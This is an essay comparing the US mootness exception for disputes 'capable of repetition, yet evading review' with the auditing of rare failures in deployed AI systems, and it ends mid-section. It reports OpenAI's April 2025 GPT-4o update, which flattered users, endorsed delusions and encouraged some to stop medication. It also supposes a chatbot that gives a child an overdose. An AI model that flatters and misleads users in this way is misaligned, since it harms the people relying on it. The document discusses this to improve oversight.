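# Harms that recur across many users but evade review in any single case: the capable-of-repetition doctrine as a model for auditing rare AI failures

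## How US courts treat expired disputes, and the exception for those that recur

If a dispute ends before judgment, because the contested rule has lapsed or no longer affects the person suing, a US federal court must normally dismiss the case. Lawyers call this rule mootness. It has an old exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning that they end too quickly for any court to decide them and are likely to recur. Some failures of artificial intelligence systems have the same two features, which makes those systems similarly difficult to judge.

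Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can give her child, and it names a dose several times too high. She asks again and gets the right figure. She may or may not report the error. Three months later the developer replaces the model. An engineer who then investigates has at most one saved transcript, and the model no longer runs. The bad answer may have been a fluke that would hardly ever have come up again. It may equally have been one of several thousand, each given to a different parent who had no way of knowing about the others. No one could tell which from her conversation, or from any other parent's, because each would look like an isolated error.

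Her bad answer is a deployed AI failure, meaning a harmful or wrong output or action of an AI system in real use rather than in a test. How much it matters depends largely on the failure rate, the share of uses in which that kind of failure occurs. At a rate of one in a million, a system that handles fifty million uses a day will produce about fifty such failures daily, while a person who uses it three times a day would wait some nine hundred years, on average, to meet one. Noticing such failures is the job of an auditor, meaning anyone who examines an AI system's behaviour in order to judge it, whether the developer's own staff, a client, a regulator or an outside body. Auditors cannot investigate every odd transcript, so they need a way to decide when a failure that is already over still deserves investigation. Federal judges have worked on a similar question for more than a century.

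### Why the courts want a live dispute

Article III of the Constitution, which establishes the federal courts, gives them power over "cases" and "controversies". Justia's *Judicial Power and Jurisdiction Cases and Controversies* quotes the usual explanation that these words limit judges to questions that arise between real opponents, in a form that courts have historically been able to resolve, and keep them out of matters that belong to the other branches. The boundary is not sharp, and Justice Felix Frankfurter thought that finding it often took the "expert feel of lawyers".

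One consequence is that federal courts do not give advisory opinions, which answer legal questions outside any actual dispute. In July 1793 President George Washington had his Secretary of State write to the Justices of the Supreme Court with questions about France and American neutrality. Five Justices, including Jay and Wilson, declined to answer in a letter of 8 August. They cited the separation of the three departments of government and their own position as "Judges of a court in the last Resort". They added that the President's constitutional power to call for opinions from the heads of departments seemed purposely limited to the executive. According to the National Archives' *Letter from the Justices of the Supreme Court to President George Washington*, this refusal effectively set the precedent against advisory opinions.

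Congress later sought the same result by passing an act that authorised certain plaintiffs to sue the United States so that the courts could determine whether certain laws were valid. As vLex's *Advisory Opinion* recounts, the Supreme Court struck the act down in *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), with Justice William Day objecting that the Court would end up giving "opinions in the nature of advice concerning legislative action". The Supreme Court recently reaffirmed the bar on advisory opinions in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), with the corollary that federal courts exercise no general legal oversight of the other branches or of private entities and must wait for someone to bring them a dispute.

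Standing and mootness apply this limit at different stages of a lawsuit. Standing requires the plaintiff to have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* explains that the injury requirement screens out people who have only a general legal or policy objection to what the defendant did. Mootness concerns events after the suit begins, and requires a court to dismiss a case once nothing it decides can affect the parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Mootness* lists the usual causes: a change in the law, a change in the parties' situation, or an act by one of them that ends the dispute.

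Carol Sosna's challenge to an Iowa divorce law shows how a live dispute can expire during a lawsuit. Sosna moved from New York to Iowa in August 1972 and petitioned for divorce the following month. An Iowa court turned her away because state law required a year's residence first, so she challenged that law in federal court. By the time her case reached the Supreme Court, she had lived in Iowa for well over a year and had obtained a divorce elsewhere. In *Sosna v. Iowa* (1975), the Court accepted that these two facts together would have required dismissal if she had sued only for herself. Her case survived because she also represented other new residents of the state.

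When a court dismisses a case as moot, it does not decide whether the challenged rule is legal. This does little harm if the rule is gone for good, but more if officials are about to apply it to the next person, whose case will expire in the same way.

### The wharf at Galveston

The exception for recurring disputes goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Pacific Terminal Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission and Young* (1911). The company owned wharves at Galveston, Texas, and charged exporters 20 cents for every short ton of cottonseed cake and meal that crossed its two general piers. It then spent about $65,000 to build a third pier for a single exporter, E. H. Young. He paid a flat rent of $15,000 a year instead of the per-ton charge and installed his own machinery on the pier to grind the cake into meal. The parties agreed that the arrangement earned him 30 to 40 cents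 a ton on top of his ordinary profit. In the year to September 1907, he exported 105,000 tons of cake and about as much meal. All the other exporters together exported 50,000 tons of the two products, and some of them had left the trade since he began.

In September 1907 one of his rivals, Carl Eichenberg, complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated the railways. The following June the Commission ordered the terminal company to stop favouring Young. The order was to last at least two years and took effect on 15 November 1908, after a postponement. The company sued to block the order. Young, who stood to lose his pier, filed his own claim in the same suit, and the lower court dismissed both. The Supreme Court heard the appeals on 9 December 1910, just over three weeks after the two years ended.

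The Supreme Court had before it a motion to dismiss the appeal as moot because the order had expired. Justice Joseph McKenna, writing for the Court, accepted the general rule that an appeal must end if some event makes effective relief impossible, but he gave two reasons for hearing this one. The first was that the expired order might still serve, to an extent he declined to define, as the basis of further proceedings. The second, which he called a "broader consideration", was that the questions behind the Commission's orders were usually continuing ones, and it would be wrong for "short-term orders, capable of repetition, yet evading review" to defeat any attempt to settle them. Otherwise the government on one occasion and the railways on another would have "their rights determined by the Commission without a chance of redress".

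McKenna drew on two earlier decisions. In one, a group of railways had dissolved the association that the government was suing over, but the Court judged their agreement anyway because the companies could not end the public's rights by their own act. In the other, a federal appeals court ruled on a Boise City water rate whose term had expired, partly because its answer might guide the city's authorities when they next had to set a rate. This reasoning is perhaps the closest any of these judges came to describing the purpose of an audit, whose findings come too late for the case that prompted it but can help people handle the next one.

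*Muskrat* appears in the same volume of the Court's reports as the Galveston case, some 150 pages earlier, so the Justices refused to advise Congress and agreed to rule on an expired order within a single term. The two decisions can be reconciled because the Commission had issued a real order against a company that went to court to fight it, whereas the plaintiffs in *Muskrat* were only using a statute that let them ask the Court a question.

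The terminal company won the right to a decision but lost the case. The Court found that Young had an advantage other shippers could not obtain, held that "all shippers must be treated alike" and left the Commission's order in place. The exception governs only whether a court will consider an expired dispute and has no bearing on who is right. An audit rule modelled on it would likewise set when an auditor investigates, with no presumption that the developer was at fault.

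### The two-part test

McKenna's phrase was a loose one. He did not specify how short-lived an order had to be, or who had to be at risk of the next one. The Court tightened both points in 1975, and the wording that lawyers still use comes from *Weinstein v. Bradford*, decided that December, in which the Supreme Court credited the limits to *Sosna*. Outside class actions, a case must now satisfy two conditions:

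1. The challenged action was "too short to be fully litigated prior to its cessation or expiration".
2. There is a "reasonable expectation" that "the same complaining party" will face the same action again.

The second condition, the same-party requirement, narrowed the exception most. McKenna had written about the government and the carriers in general, and about interests "of a public character". Since 1975, a person who sues alone has had to show that the next order will probably apply to that same person.

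Courts still use the test regularly. Pregnant women challenging abortion laws have relied on the exception, as have, less often, challengers to election laws. Amar and Mazzone (2025), in *An Open Letter to the Supreme Court*, explain that litigation takes time and that in such settings the dispute will always end first. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Justice Kagan (2025) applied the test to a levy on telecommunications companies, which the Federal Communications Commission resets every three months to subsidise communications services. A carrier, several consumers and a non-profit, Consumers' Research, had challenged the rate for the first quarter of 2022. By the time the Justices took up the case, the challengers had paid, and a court might have been unable to order a refund. Kagan held that the case was not moot because three months was too short for the courts to complete their review,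 and it was reasonable to expect that the challengers would have to make the same kind of payments again.

The rate for the first quarter of 2022 will never return, and neither could the Commission's order of 1908, so "same kind" has to refer to a type of event. A court that defines the type broadly will find recurrence more easily than one that defines it narrowly. An auditor also has to choose how broadly to define a failure. "Overdoses of this painkiller for children" and "wrong medical figures" both fairly describe what the chatbot got wrong, but they will have very different failure rates.

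If Article III gives courts power over live cases only, it is also hard to see how they can gain power over other cases because an issue keeps evading review. Chief Justice William Rehnquist made this point in a 1988 concurrence, writing that Article III "does not except from this requirement" lawsuits that are capable of repetition. Hall (2009) cites that opinion as an early argument that the exceptions to mootness undermine the whole idea of it as a limit on the courts' jurisdiction. Lindley (2023), in *The Constitutional Model of Mootness*, argues that where the same plaintiff is at risk, there is no exception, because the court has merely shifted its attention from a present harm to a potential future one. Lindley adds that the future harm may be likely enough to count once a judge considers it using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in response to new evidence.

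Lindley's reading seems more useful for AI, whatever its merits as constitutional law. On that reading, the expired event is evidence about the next one, whose probability an auditor can at least try to estimate.

### The proposed comparison

The comparison between this doctrine and AI auditing is a proposal, with no established audit method behind it. The model's behaviour corresponds to the disputed order, the user who received the bad answer to the plaintiff, and the auditor to the court. The order's expiry corresponds to the end of the conversation and, later, to the withdrawal of the model version, the fixed release that gave the answer. The prospect of another order corresponds to the failure rate across all future uses. If these matches hold, an auditor has good reason to investigate a past failure whenever failures of that kind disappear before anyone can study them and are likely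 to recur. The following sections test each match, and some already look weak. A regulator issues an order deliberately and in writing, whereas a model may produce a bad answer by chance and never repeat it. The user is also an awkward match for the plaintiff. About fifty other people will encounter the failure tomorrow, but a user who would wait nine hundred years for the next one can hardly have a reasonable expectation of encountering it.

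## How a harm escapes review: short-lived orders and short-lived AI failures

The "evading review" half of the two-part test concerns only how long a dispute lasts, not how many people it affected, whether they noticed, or how much each lost. AI failures can go unexamined because of any of these factors, so the doctrine covers only part of the problem.

### How short is too short

Pregnancy is the best-known example. Jane Roe sued a Texas district attorney over the state's abortion laws in March 1970, and the Supreme Court decided her case, *Roe v. Wade*, almost three years later, in 1973. The district attorney argued that the case was moot because a 1970 pregnancy could no longer expose her or anyone else to those laws. Justice Harry Blackmun rejected this argument. He wrote that a normal pregnancy lasts 266 days, which is shorter than the usual appeal, so if the end of a pregnancy ended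 the case, such suits would seldom get beyond the trial court. The Court overruled *Roe*'s abortion holding in 2022 for reasons unrelated to mootness.

Government contracts can last longer and still end before the courts finish reviewing them. In February 2012 the Department of Veterans Affairs bought an emergency-notification service for four medical centres from a company not owned by a veteran. Kingdomware Technologies, a disabled veteran's small business, argued that the Department should have limited the competition to veteran-owned firms, as a federal statute required whenever at least two of them were likely to bid at a fair price. The work finished in May 2013. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), no judge could stop the work or reopen the bidding. Justice Clarence Thomas nevertheless found that the case was not moot, because the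 contracts had taken less than two years to perform and the Galveston decision had already treated two years as too short. His opinion, as Blackman (2016) quotes it, repeats that the exception applies "only in exceptional situations", although government contracts that run for about a year are not unusual.

Some disputes expire quickly because the law sets a deadline. In 2021, the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the *Kingdomware* test to protests over contract awards, which the Government Accountability Office must decide within 100 days. The telephone levy in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* lasted three months.

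These periods are short only compared with litigation, which took four years in Kingdomware's case. An auditor who applies the test to AI therefore needs to know how long the failing system stays in service and how long it takes someone to notice the failure and study it. An auditor with access to the system should need far less time than an appeals court, so a year in service may be plenty of time for an audit if someone notices the failure early.

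### The footnote in *Consumers' Research*

When the Supreme Court agreed to hear the telephone case, it told the parties to address whether the case was moot because the challengers had never sought preliminary relief, a temporary order to block the levy during the suit. Several federal appeals courts would have dismissed the case for that omission, because they allowed a party to use the exception only if it had first asked for such an order. Crews's *The Redressability Problem in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, written before the argument, linked the Court's question to rulings that deny the exception to plaintiffs whose own "procedural missteps" prevented review.

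Kagan addressed this in her first footnote. Both sides already agreed that the case was not moot. She wrote that the Court's earlier decisions "have never hinted at such a requirement", citing *Kingdomware* and a 1978 case, *SEC v. Sloan*. She reasoned that the exception exists because of "the nature of some controversies" and does not depend on "the parties' litigating decisions". The quarter would have ended on the same day even if the challengers had filed an emergency motion.

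The government had made a similar argument nine years earlier, when it opposed Kingdomware. In its brief, the Department of Justice (2015) conceded that a temporary order can sometimes give courts more time, but pointed out that it "cannot prevent a fixed end date from arriving". Kingdomware's failure to ask for such an order should therefore not count against the company.

Crews, who had worked on the telephone litigation as a lawyer for the Federal Communications Commission, raised a different objection, that the challengers had other ways to get a ruling. The carrier could have paid under protest and appealed, or sued in a district court to block future collection. In his view, the exception developed for people with no adequate alternative. Kagan's footnote does not address this point, but an auditor probably should. If a model still in service makes the same mistake, studying it is easier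 than reconstructing one the developer has withdrawn.

The footnote is about lawsuits, and applying it to people who use AI systems is an extrapolation. If an auditor examined only failures that users had reported before the developer replaced the model, that rule would resemble the one Kagan rejected, and her reasoning would count against it. The mother who got a dangerous dose from the chatbot, asked again and moved on did nothing to make the failure short-lived, since the developer decided when to replace the model. Her silence is therefore a poor reason not to investigate the failure.

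However, the footnote does not excuse complete silence. Consumers' Research had objected to the levy in written comments before it took effect, and then went to court. Kagan excused the challengers from one procedural step after they had taken several others. Unlike a court, which needs someone to sue, an auditor can search a developer's records without waiting for a complaint. But if no record of the conversation survives, or the auditor may not read it, a user's silence can still leave nothing to examine.

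### Six ways an AI failure escapes examination

An AI failure may go unexamined because:

1. the developer changes or withdraws the model version;
2. the failure is too rare to stand out;
3. the user does not know that anything went wrong;
4. the logs are private;
5. the harm is too small for one person to pursue;
6. someone closes the complaint as isolated or not reproducible.

Only the withdrawal of the model version is a true counterpart of "evading review". If the developer kept the same version running forever, the auditor would have as much time as any investigation needed, and the first problem would disappear. The other five would remain, although rarity would become less of an obstacle as more cases accumulated.

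### How long a model version lasts

Developers publish retirement dates for the models they offer through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets other companies' software use a model. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page, and counts each model's time to retirement from the date in its name. The OpenAI dates are scheduled shutdowns.

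| Model version | Date in name | Leaves service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 release) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 |

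A year or two would be too short for Supreme Court review but is long enough for most audits. The notice periods for retiring a model are shorter. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for public models. OpenAI normally gives six months for its main models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

These figures make the position of ordinary users look better than it is, because most of them talk to a chatbot whose model the developer can change at any time. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, or roughly one every ten weeks, which is slightly more often than the Commission resets its telephone levy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it moved ChatGPT users off the older models without warning, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

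Even an unchanged model can behave differently from one week to the next, because its behaviour also depends on the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding assistant in spring 2026. On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and it reversed that change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug, fixed on 10 April, that made the model lose its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at coding, and removed it four days later. An auditor who had kept an exact copy of the model, but not the surrounding software and its settings, could not have recreated any of the three problems.

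The comparison with the courts also starts to weaken here. When the Commission's order against the Galveston terminal expired, the company lost its chance of a useful remedy, but the evidence survived because anyone could still read the order. The same was true of Kingdomware's contract. When a developer withdraws a model, most of the evidence goes with it, because the obvious way to learn how often the model gives a dangerous dose is to ask it the same question many times. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models it retires. It has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and hopes to make old models public again one day. For now, preservation helps only people the company allows to use those models. Expiry is therefore a more serious obstacle for an auditor than for a judge, and the natural response is to preserve the whole system,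 including its settings, before it changes.

### When the model is still running

Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2025 illustrates several of the other ways a failure can escape review. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first of three bugs appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, where the model gave worse answers. Users soon began to complain, but the company could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then two more bugs had appeared. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the first bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, a month after the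 bug first appeared.

A failure rate of 0.8% is high compared with the failures discussed here. The painkiller error, at one in a million, would be 8,000 times rarer. Rarity did not hide the telephone levy, which applied to every contributing carrier, or the Texas abortion laws, which the state had published. A longer review period would only partly help an auditor find such a rare error, since the auditor would also need to work out statistically how many uses to examine.

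Privacy protections also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they also kept engineers from the exchanges they needed to identify and reproduce the bugs. If a user doesn't report a failure, even the developer's own staff may be unable to examine it, although the conversation is still on the company's servers. More time would not solve this, because the auditor needs either permission to read private conversations or a method that does not require reading them.

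The bugs were also hard to reproduce. One came from the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for its chips. Whether it appeared could depend on which operations had run just before or whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt might succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced this bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. That was sensible, because when a failure occurs partly by chance, one good answer is little evidence that the bug is absent.

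Something similar happened the following spring, when neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the coding assistant reproduced the complaints at first. Two unrelated experiments had helped hide the lost-reasoning bug from staff. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use exactly the version that the public gets. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users had reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. A support worker could easily have closed each complaint as a one-off. The equivalent in court would be deciding a case wrongly, which is a different fault from never reviewing it.

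Some failures are too small for anyone to pursue. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The company found the pattern only when it counted words across its traffic and saw that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Later analysis traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". No user needed a remedy for this habit, but a small bias in financial or medical answers could be just as hard to see in one conversation. Courts have other ways to handle small claims, notably the class action, because the exception for short-lived disputes doesn't address the size of a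 claim.

The remaining case is the user who does not know about the harm. Roe knew that she was pregnant, Kingdomware knew that it had lost the contract, and the telephone challengers knew what they had paid, but a parent who trusts the chatbot's first answer and never asks again does not know that it was wrong. This may be the hardest of the six for any system that relies on complaints, because people are less likely to report a wrong answer when it is convincing.

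### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described uncritical praise for almost any idea and support for "outright delusions". *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

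According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in general use for only three or four days.

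OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before release. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor guide to sycophancy, since people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse as a lack of foresight, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's own statement of how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told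 Fortune (2025).

The update lasted only a few days because people noticed it, and OpenAI then studied it closely, so its short life does not make it a failure that almost evaded review. It was also unusually easy to notice. Willison (2025), writing on 30 April, called it "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem appeared to affect all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming examples that people wanted to share. They argue that many serious flaws affect only a small group of users and would never make a popular post.

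Suppose instead that the update had made GPT-4o too agreeable only when people with one particular illness said they wanted to stop treatment. The standard evaluations would probably still have looked good, the A/B test might not have included a single such conversation, and the expert testers would have had little reason to try one. Most affected users would have been pleased with the answer, and the few who later regretted stopping might have blamed themselves or their illness. With no public outcry, OpenAI would have had no reason to restore the old version, so the failure would have harmed people for far longer than four days. It might then have ended with the next routine update, about ten weeks later, before anyone had connected the cases.

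An outside researcher who became suspicious of the April 2025 GPT-4o update today would have trouble testing it. The two GPT-4o releases that OpenAI lists for shutdown in January 2027 date from August and November 2024, so both predate it. The researcher could still test later models for the same fault, since a new version does not always remove the cause of an old failure. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that had encouraged mentions of goblins, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

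## Who must face the harm again: the same person, a class, or the public

A fault that survives from one model version to the next will keep harming people, but mostly different people each time. This matters little to an auditor, but under the same-party requirement, federal courts usually dismiss one person's moot case if the harm is likely to recur only to others. The requirement is therefore the largest obstacle to borrowing the doctrine for AI.

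### The prisoner who no longer needed parole

Bradford, a prisoner in North Carolina, sued the members of the state's Board of Parole, claiming that the Constitution entitled him to certain procedures when they considered his release. He asked to sue on behalf of other prisoners too, but the trial judge refused to certify a class and dismissed his complaint. An appeals court then ruled in his favour. Several other appeals courts had ruled differently on the question, so the Supreme Court agreed in June 1975 to hear the case. By then the Board had paroled him temporarily, in December 1974, and his supervision had ended completely in March 1975.

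In *Weinstein v. Bradford*, Bradford told the U.S. Supreme Court that his case was moot, while the Board, which had lost in the appeals court, argued that the issue was capable of repetition. The Court agreed with Bradford and ordered his complaint dismissed, which also erased his earlier victory. It accepted that the Board would keep applying its procedures to whoever was in the system "at any given moment", but saw "no demonstrated probability" that Bradford would be among them. It contrasted him with an employer in an earlier case that bargained regularly with the same union and could therefore expect more strikes like the one that led to its lawsuit.

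The Board's practice was certain to continue, and the Justices had thought the legal question important enough to take up. They left it unanswered only because the next prisoner to face the Board would be someone else. A user who complains about a chatbot's bad answer is in Bradford's position from the start, since the chatbot will probably repeat the mistake with another person.

### How likely is likely enough

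In 1980 a Nebraska judge denied bail to a man named Hunt, who was awaiting trial for several sexual assaults, because the state's constitution ruled out bail for such crimes when the proof was evident. Hunt challenged that provision in federal court. By early November the state courts had convicted him three times, so he was no longer awaiting trial on those charges. A federal appeals court struck the provision down anyway. It reasoned that Nebraska's highest court might overturn all three convictions and that Hunt might then ask for bail again.

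The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. Hunt* (1982) found this too remote. It wrote that a "mere physical or theoretical possibility" of recurrence was not enough, because otherwise "virtually any matter of short duration would be reviewable". It required a "reasonable expectation" or a "demonstrated probability" that Hunt would be in the same position again.

Six years later, in *Honig v. Doe* (1988), the Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed about whether those two phrases mean the same thing. In November 1980, San Francisco school officials had indefinitely suspended two emotionally disturbed students while trying to expel them. A federal law required schools to leave disabled children where they were during such disputes. The case took seven years to reach the Court. One student, known in the case as John Doe, was by then 24 and too old for the law to protect, so his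 claim was moot. The other, Jack Smith, was 20 and still eligible, but he had left school and moved out of the district, and his lawyer could not say whether he would go back. At oral argument, the government's lawyer suggested that Smith might conceivably return to the San Francisco schools. A Justice replied that the same was true of anybody in the country.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, nevertheless kept Smith's claim alive. Smith's disability was largely an inability to control his behaviour, so further trouble was likely in any school. The state superintendent also argued that every California district could exclude dangerous students on its own authority. Brennan wrote in a footnote that the Court's concern was whether the dispute could recur, and that Smith did not have to show recurrence was "more probable than not".

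Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the two phrases joined by "or" in *Murphy* state a single standard, because "No one expects that to happen which he does not think probable". If they set different standards, he argued, the test would resemble a law that gave the vote to people who are "18 or 21". He added that the dispute could recur only if Smith returned to public school, officials placed him somewhere that could not cope with him, he behaved dangerously again, and local officials tried to remove him without the state stopping them. Scalia thought nobody had shown that either of the first two events was probable.

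Even if each of the four events had a 70% chance of following the one before, all four would happen only 24% of the time. Brennan gave no figure, but that might count as a reasonable expectation under his footnote, and it would certainly fail under Scalia's reading.

### One user and ten million conversations

The typical user of an AI system would do badly under either reading. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every 100,000, and every conversation carries the same risk. (An auditor would first have to estimate that rate, which is a problem in itself.) Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, or about three a day, will meet the failure at least once in that year with probability

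1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. That person would have to keep up the habit for 69 years before the chance of meeting the failure passed one half. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day, however, it gives about 100 dangerous answers daily. The individual fails the test, while for the population the next failure is, on average, less than a quarter of an hour away.

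The two results describe the same events. At 1,000 conversations per user, the service has 3.65 million users, and about 36,000 of them will encounter the failure this year. If their risk next year is the same as everyone else's, about 360 of them will encounter it again. The harm would recur to the same person within that time only in those 360 cases, and no one could identify those people in advance.

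Much depends on the assumption of equal risk. Suppose all the dangerous answers occur in conversations about children's medicines, which make up one conversation in 1,000. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but within those conversations it is one in 100. A parent of a chronically ill child who asks about doses every week then has a 41% chance of encountering the failure within a year. This parent resembles Jack Smith, whose own condition made a repeat likely, and could perhaps meet Brennan's standard, though not Scalia's. People who have encountered a failure once are also more likely than average to ask the kind of questions that provoke it. An auditor should therefore look for groups at higher risk before concluding that a failure is rare for everyone.

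### Counting across a class

Federal courts can consider harm to other people if the plaintiff formally represents them. In Carol Sosna's challenge to Iowa's divorce law, the Supreme Court did not rely on her facing the one-year residence rule again, which would have required her to leave Iowa, return and seek another divorce within a year. But when the trial court certified the class of new residents she represented, the class gained a legal status separate from her own interest, and Iowa would certainly go on enforcing the rule against its members. Justice Rehnquist added that no single challenger would stay subject to a one-year rule long enough to finish a lawsuit, so many federal claims would have no one to press them if every such case ended with the named plaintiff's own dispute. He also said that this practical concern could not by itself override Article III.

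Justice Byron White dissented. Sosna no longer had a stake in the case, and he considered the class a legal fiction made up of "faceless, unnamed individuals", which left her lawyer as the only identifiable person with a continuing interest. White's phrase, though meant as a criticism, fairly describes the people who will receive the chatbot's next 100 dangerous answers. They are real and their number is fairly predictable, although no one can name them yet.

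A month after *Sosna*, the Supreme Court dealt with a class whose members came and went even faster. Prosecutors in Florida could charge a suspect without asking a judge whether there was probable cause to hold him, and the Court noted that his first formal hearing often came a month or more after the arrest. Two detainees in Dade County, Pugh and Henderson, brought a class action for the right to a prompt hearing before a judge. *Sosna* required the named plaintiff to have a live claim when the trial court certified the class, and by then Pugh and Henderson may no longer have had one. *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) made an exception because nobody could tell whether any particular detainee would remain in custody long enough for a judge to certify a class, but some detainees would certainly always be in the same position. The plaintiffs' lawyer was also a public defender, so the Court could safely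 assume he had other clients among them. The Court then held that a judge must find probable cause before the state can detain a suspect for an extended period.

In *United States Parole Commission v. Geraghty* (1980), a federal prisoner named John Geraghty challenged the guidelines under which the Commission had denied him parole, and asked to represent all federal prisoners who were or would become eligible for it. The trial judge refused to certify the class and ruled against him, and he left prison while his appeal was pending. His situation was close to Bradford's, except that he was still trying to represent a class when he reached the Supreme Court. The Justices held, five to four, that he could continue to appeal the refusal. The underlying claim could go forward only if he won that appeal and a court then certified the class, whose members would keep the claim alive.

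These decisions bring the doctrine much closer to an auditor's view. By 1980 a federal court could rule on a practice that no longer affected the person who had complained, because it was sure to affect others. But the plaintiff still had to seek class certification, and the Court has since refused to relax that condition.

### No class without certification

The refusal came in a case about shackling defendants in the Southern District of California. At the request of the federal marshals, judges there let them bring defendants in custody to nonjury hearings in full restraints, with their hands cuffed and chained to the waist and their feet chained together. Those restrained included a blind man and a woman in a wheelchair. Four defendants objected. Before the appeals court could rule, three had pleaded guilty and the trial court had dismissed the charges against the fourth. The appeals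 court struck the policy down anyway, reasoning that the four wanted relief for every defendant in custody in the district, which made their case a "functional class action".

In *United States v. Sanchez-Gomez* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that a lawsuit gains the legal status of a class action merely because a victory would help other people in the same position. Certification gives a class its separate legal existence, and its members may then be bound by the result. *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) had applied only to class actions.

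Two of the defendants also argued that they would probably be shackled again themselves. Both had entered the country illegally, and they cited a government report which found that 38% of people sentenced for illegal entry or re-entry in 2013 had already been deported and returned illegally at least once. Both men had in fact crossed the border again after their release and been charged with new offences, which was strong evidence that the harm could recur. Roberts still found the case moot, because federal courts assume that people will obey valid criminal laws. He distinguished the men from Jack Smith, who could not control his behaviour, because they could choose not to cross the border again.

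The second half of the test therefore involves more than probability, since courts exclude some likely futures on principle. This principle would not affect a parent who asks a chatbot about medicine, because asking is legal. The refusal to recognise a functional class would be a greater problem. Fifty parents who report the same kind of overdose have much in common, but no judge has certified them as a class, so a federal court would consider each parent's prospects separately. An auditor has no reason to copy this approach. Courts require certification largely because a judgment can bind people who never took part in the case, whereas an audit does not stop any user from complaining or suing.

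### The states' public-interest exception

Article III binds only the federal courts, and most states give their own courts more freedom to hear moot cases. Under the public-interest exception, a state court may decide an expired dispute that is likely to recur for anyone, even if the person who sued will not face the harm again, as long as the question matters enough to the public. Alaska's courts consider whether the issue is capable of repetition, whether mootness might repeatedly keep them from reviewing it, and whether it is important enough to justify an exception. The US Supreme Court declined to adopt a similar exception from the state of Washington in *DeFunis v. Odegaard* (1974) because mootness in a federal court is a federal question.

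Lower courts in Texas used the exception until May 2025. The case that ended its use began ten years earlier, when Grassroots Leadership, a civil-rights group, challenged a state rule for licensing two centres, at Dilley and Karnes, where the federal government held migrant mothers and their children. Under a federal consent decree, the centres needed licences to hold children for long. Several detained mothers joined the suit. They complained that the rule let children share bedrooms with unrelated adults, and alleged that one mother's child had been sexually assaulted as a result.

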